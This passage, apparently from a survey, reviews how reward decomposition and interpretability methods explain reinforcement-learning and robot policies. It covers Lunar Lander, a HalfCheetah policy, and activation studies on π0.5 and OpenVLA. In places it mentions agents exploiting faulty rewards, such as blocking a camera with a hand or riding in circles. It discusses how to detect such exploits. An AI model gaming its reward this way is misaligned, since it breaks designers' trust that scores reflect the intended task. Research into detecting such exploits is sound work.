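To find out why training favoured a behaviour, researchers can remove one term of the reward and train again. This tests the term's effect directly but takes a lot of computation, since testing each of ten terms with five random seeds requires 50 training runs.

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed a cheaper method. If the reward is a sum of terms, an agent can learn a separate Q-value, or estimated return, for each term, and these add up to the total. For a walker with three terms,

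Q(s, a) = Q_progress(s, a) + Q_falling(s, a) + Q_effort(s, a).

Here are invented values for a walker early in training, when most of its steps end in a fall.

| Reward term | Stand still | Step forward | Advantage of standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward progress | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Falling | −5 | −40 | 35 |
| Motor effort | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Total | −6 | −36 | 30 |

The separate values show that the walker stands mainly because of the falling penalty, which the totals alone don't show. Without the falling term, stepping would be worth 4 and standing −1, so the walker would step. It would still stand if only the effort term were removed. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such explanations by listing only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here, that set contains only the falling penalty, because standing's advantage of 35 on that term exceeds its disadvantage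 of 8.

Juozapaitis and colleagues worked with agents that choose from a short list of actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to continuous control. It measures a reward term's influence by how steeply the term's Q-value changes when the agent varies its action slightly. A term worth 2 points that depends strongly on the torque therefore has more influence than a term worth 50 points whatever the torque.

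In one of their tasks, a two-legged robot has to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the falling penalty influenced the robot's actions more than the reward for progress did, and the robot's predicted progress was close to zero. Random movements are far more likely to make this robot fall than walk, so it learned to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the falling penalty at 1% of its normal weight and gradually raising it to 100%. Over ten runs, the robots made significantly more progress early in training. In the invented example, any weight below about 14% would make stepping the better choice. Robots trained with the full penalty throughout also learned to walk eventually, so the penalty only delayed learning.

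Both teams also studied Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that the shaping terms, such as those for speed and distance from the pad, almost entirely governed the agent's decisions. The rewards for landing safely and not crashing hardly mattered, even close to the ground. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar pattern with continuous engine control. The agents landed safely, so this wasn't an exploit, but their success depended on the shaping terms being a good guide to landing.

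These values could also be used to check a potential-based shaping term. In theory, the discounted bonuses of a correctly designed term add up to −Φ(s) from a state s, whatever the agent does next, so the term's Q-value should be the same for every action. If it differs between actions, either the estimate is inaccurate or the bonus may be changing which policy is best.

Removing terms one at a time can miss a cause when two terms have the same effect. If the effort penalty for stepping were 21 points instead of 4, removing only the falling penalty or only the effort penalty would leave the walker standing still. It would step only if the designer removed both. The separate Q-values also describe only what the agent expects under its current policy. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, they don't predict what it would learn if the reward changed.

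The estimates can also be misleading if the agent learns them the wrong way. An older method, HRA, estimates each term as though the agent will later act only to maximize that term. In a small grid world, Juozapaitis and colleagues saw an HRA agent stop next to a treasure and push against a wall until time ran out. Its estimates for staying included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, although taking the treasure would have ended the episode. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) still used HRA, after a check in a highway simulation showed that it learned about as well as a method without decomposition. That check doesn't show that the separate estimates describe what the agent will do.

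Q-values can also be split by future time step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) predicts the outcome expected at each step after an action, partly to help designers adjust the reward. For the bicycle that rode in circles, such a forecast would show the agent collecting the same reward on every lap and never reaching the goal.

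### Whether explanations help people

In both Lunar Lander studies, the people who interpreted the values had also built the method. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) instead tested explanations, including charts with one bar per reward term, on non-experts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites it as evidence that such explanations may help laypeople understand how rewards influence an agent's decisions, but adds that people would need something more before they could act on the explanations.

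Understanding an agent's trade-offs is also easier than recognising that its policy is flawed. To test whether explanations help people recognise flawed policies, researchers could show participants policies that do the intended task and policies that exploit the reward, all with similar scores. They could give explanations to only half of the participants and compare how many policies each group classifies correctly. The test should include exploits that look right on video, like the hand in front of the camera, because people can spot a robot lying on its back without any explanation.

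### Looking inside the policy

Separate Q-values describe what an agent expects, but not how its policy turns an observation into torques. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found relatively little research on the inner workings of robots' neural networks. Several studies followed in 2026.

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, examined a reward-trained HalfCheetah policy that ran well. They recorded 5,000 states and grouped similar ones so that each group led as predictably as possible to the next. This produced ten phases, such as landing on the front leg and pulling the rear leg forward. One airborne phase commonly led to either a short cycle (276 times) or a longer one (244 times). Simple formulas fitted to the policy's actions suggested that how fast the body was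 tipping influenced the joints more before the longer cycle.

Yasui and colleagues interpret this as a decision rule inside the policy, but the phases come from the robot's movements, not its network. They describe the longer cycle both as a sign of flexible control and as the cheetah's failure to return to the short one. Changing only the tipping speed in mid-air would test whether it determines the branch, but they didn't run this experiment.

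The formulas reproduced between 61% and 90% of the variation in the torques, depending on the phase. Yasui and colleagues consider this good enough to identify what the policy responds to. But even a much closer fit can miss something essential. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found this in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* with π0.5, a vision-language-action model. They replaced some of its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, with an approximation that captured more than 95% of their variation. The model's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because the approximation had averaged out the differences between stages of the movement.

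Grant and colleagues also intervened on activations to learn why such models fail when an object moves a few centimetres. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was facing a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot repeated the movements of the recorded task. In tests with a real arm, they moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. In all 50 attempts with inserted activations, the arm closed its gripper where the block had been, even when there was nothing there.

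The paper concludes that the model stores movements as positions in the workspace and doesn't adapt them to the visible object. The result varied between models, and the rate was only 52.1% for SmolVLA. The inserted activations may also have contained a nearly finished movement, which would make it less surprising that the robot carried it out. The experiment is strong evidence that these activations control the movement, but weaker evidence that the whole network ignores where the object is.

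Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tried to use activations to explain failures. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. They named features from a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it still fitted in new episodes. They then held some features at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in the model OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In the one result they describe in detail for π0.5, raising the feature for movement in one direction instead reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%.

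The explanations of failures were much less successful. A language model used the named features to write a note on each failure, but it identified the type of failure correctly in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple mechanical rule using the same record did about as well. In simulation, the named features detected π0.5's failures about as well as the full activations (AUROC 0.991 versus 0.988). On a real robot, the main detectors weren't clearly better than chance, perhaps because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only a small part of each recording showed the failure.

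Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor notes to a list of concepts that covered too few stages of the tasks. This would be a bigger problem for unanticipated solutions, because someone has to write the list before knowing what the trick is. For example, if an arm blocked the camera's view, the notes could describe only the arm's position, movements and grasp.

None of these three studies examined a policy that had learned to exploit a faulty reward. The cheetah ran as intended, and the robot arms had learned from demonstrations. The planted exploits in Opryshko and colleagues' experiments would make a good test, because the researchers already know what those exploits are.

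### Stories without a test

Many explanations in the case reports are plausible stories told after the fact. In Irpan's account, for example, the cheetah that ended up on its back first learned to fall forward and then to backflip. A researcher could test this by saving the policy at regular intervals and checking whether the steps occurred in that order. Retraining from each saved policy would then show when the cheetah became unable to recover.

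Stopping a behaviour doesn't necessarily explain it either. Dharna and colleagues write that the tokamak team removed the coils from the agent's control. If so, this would have ended the strain without revealing which combination of currents caused it. Other cases have no tested explanation, such as the PAIRED adversary that apparently recognised which player it was facing.

Even exact recordings may not reveal the cause. In RoboLab, Zhou and colleagues found objects that stuck to an open gripper or passed through it. The smaller threshold doesn't fix these faults. They also haven't yet found the cause of the false contacts that PhysX reports in RoboDojo when PhysX runs on a graphics processor.
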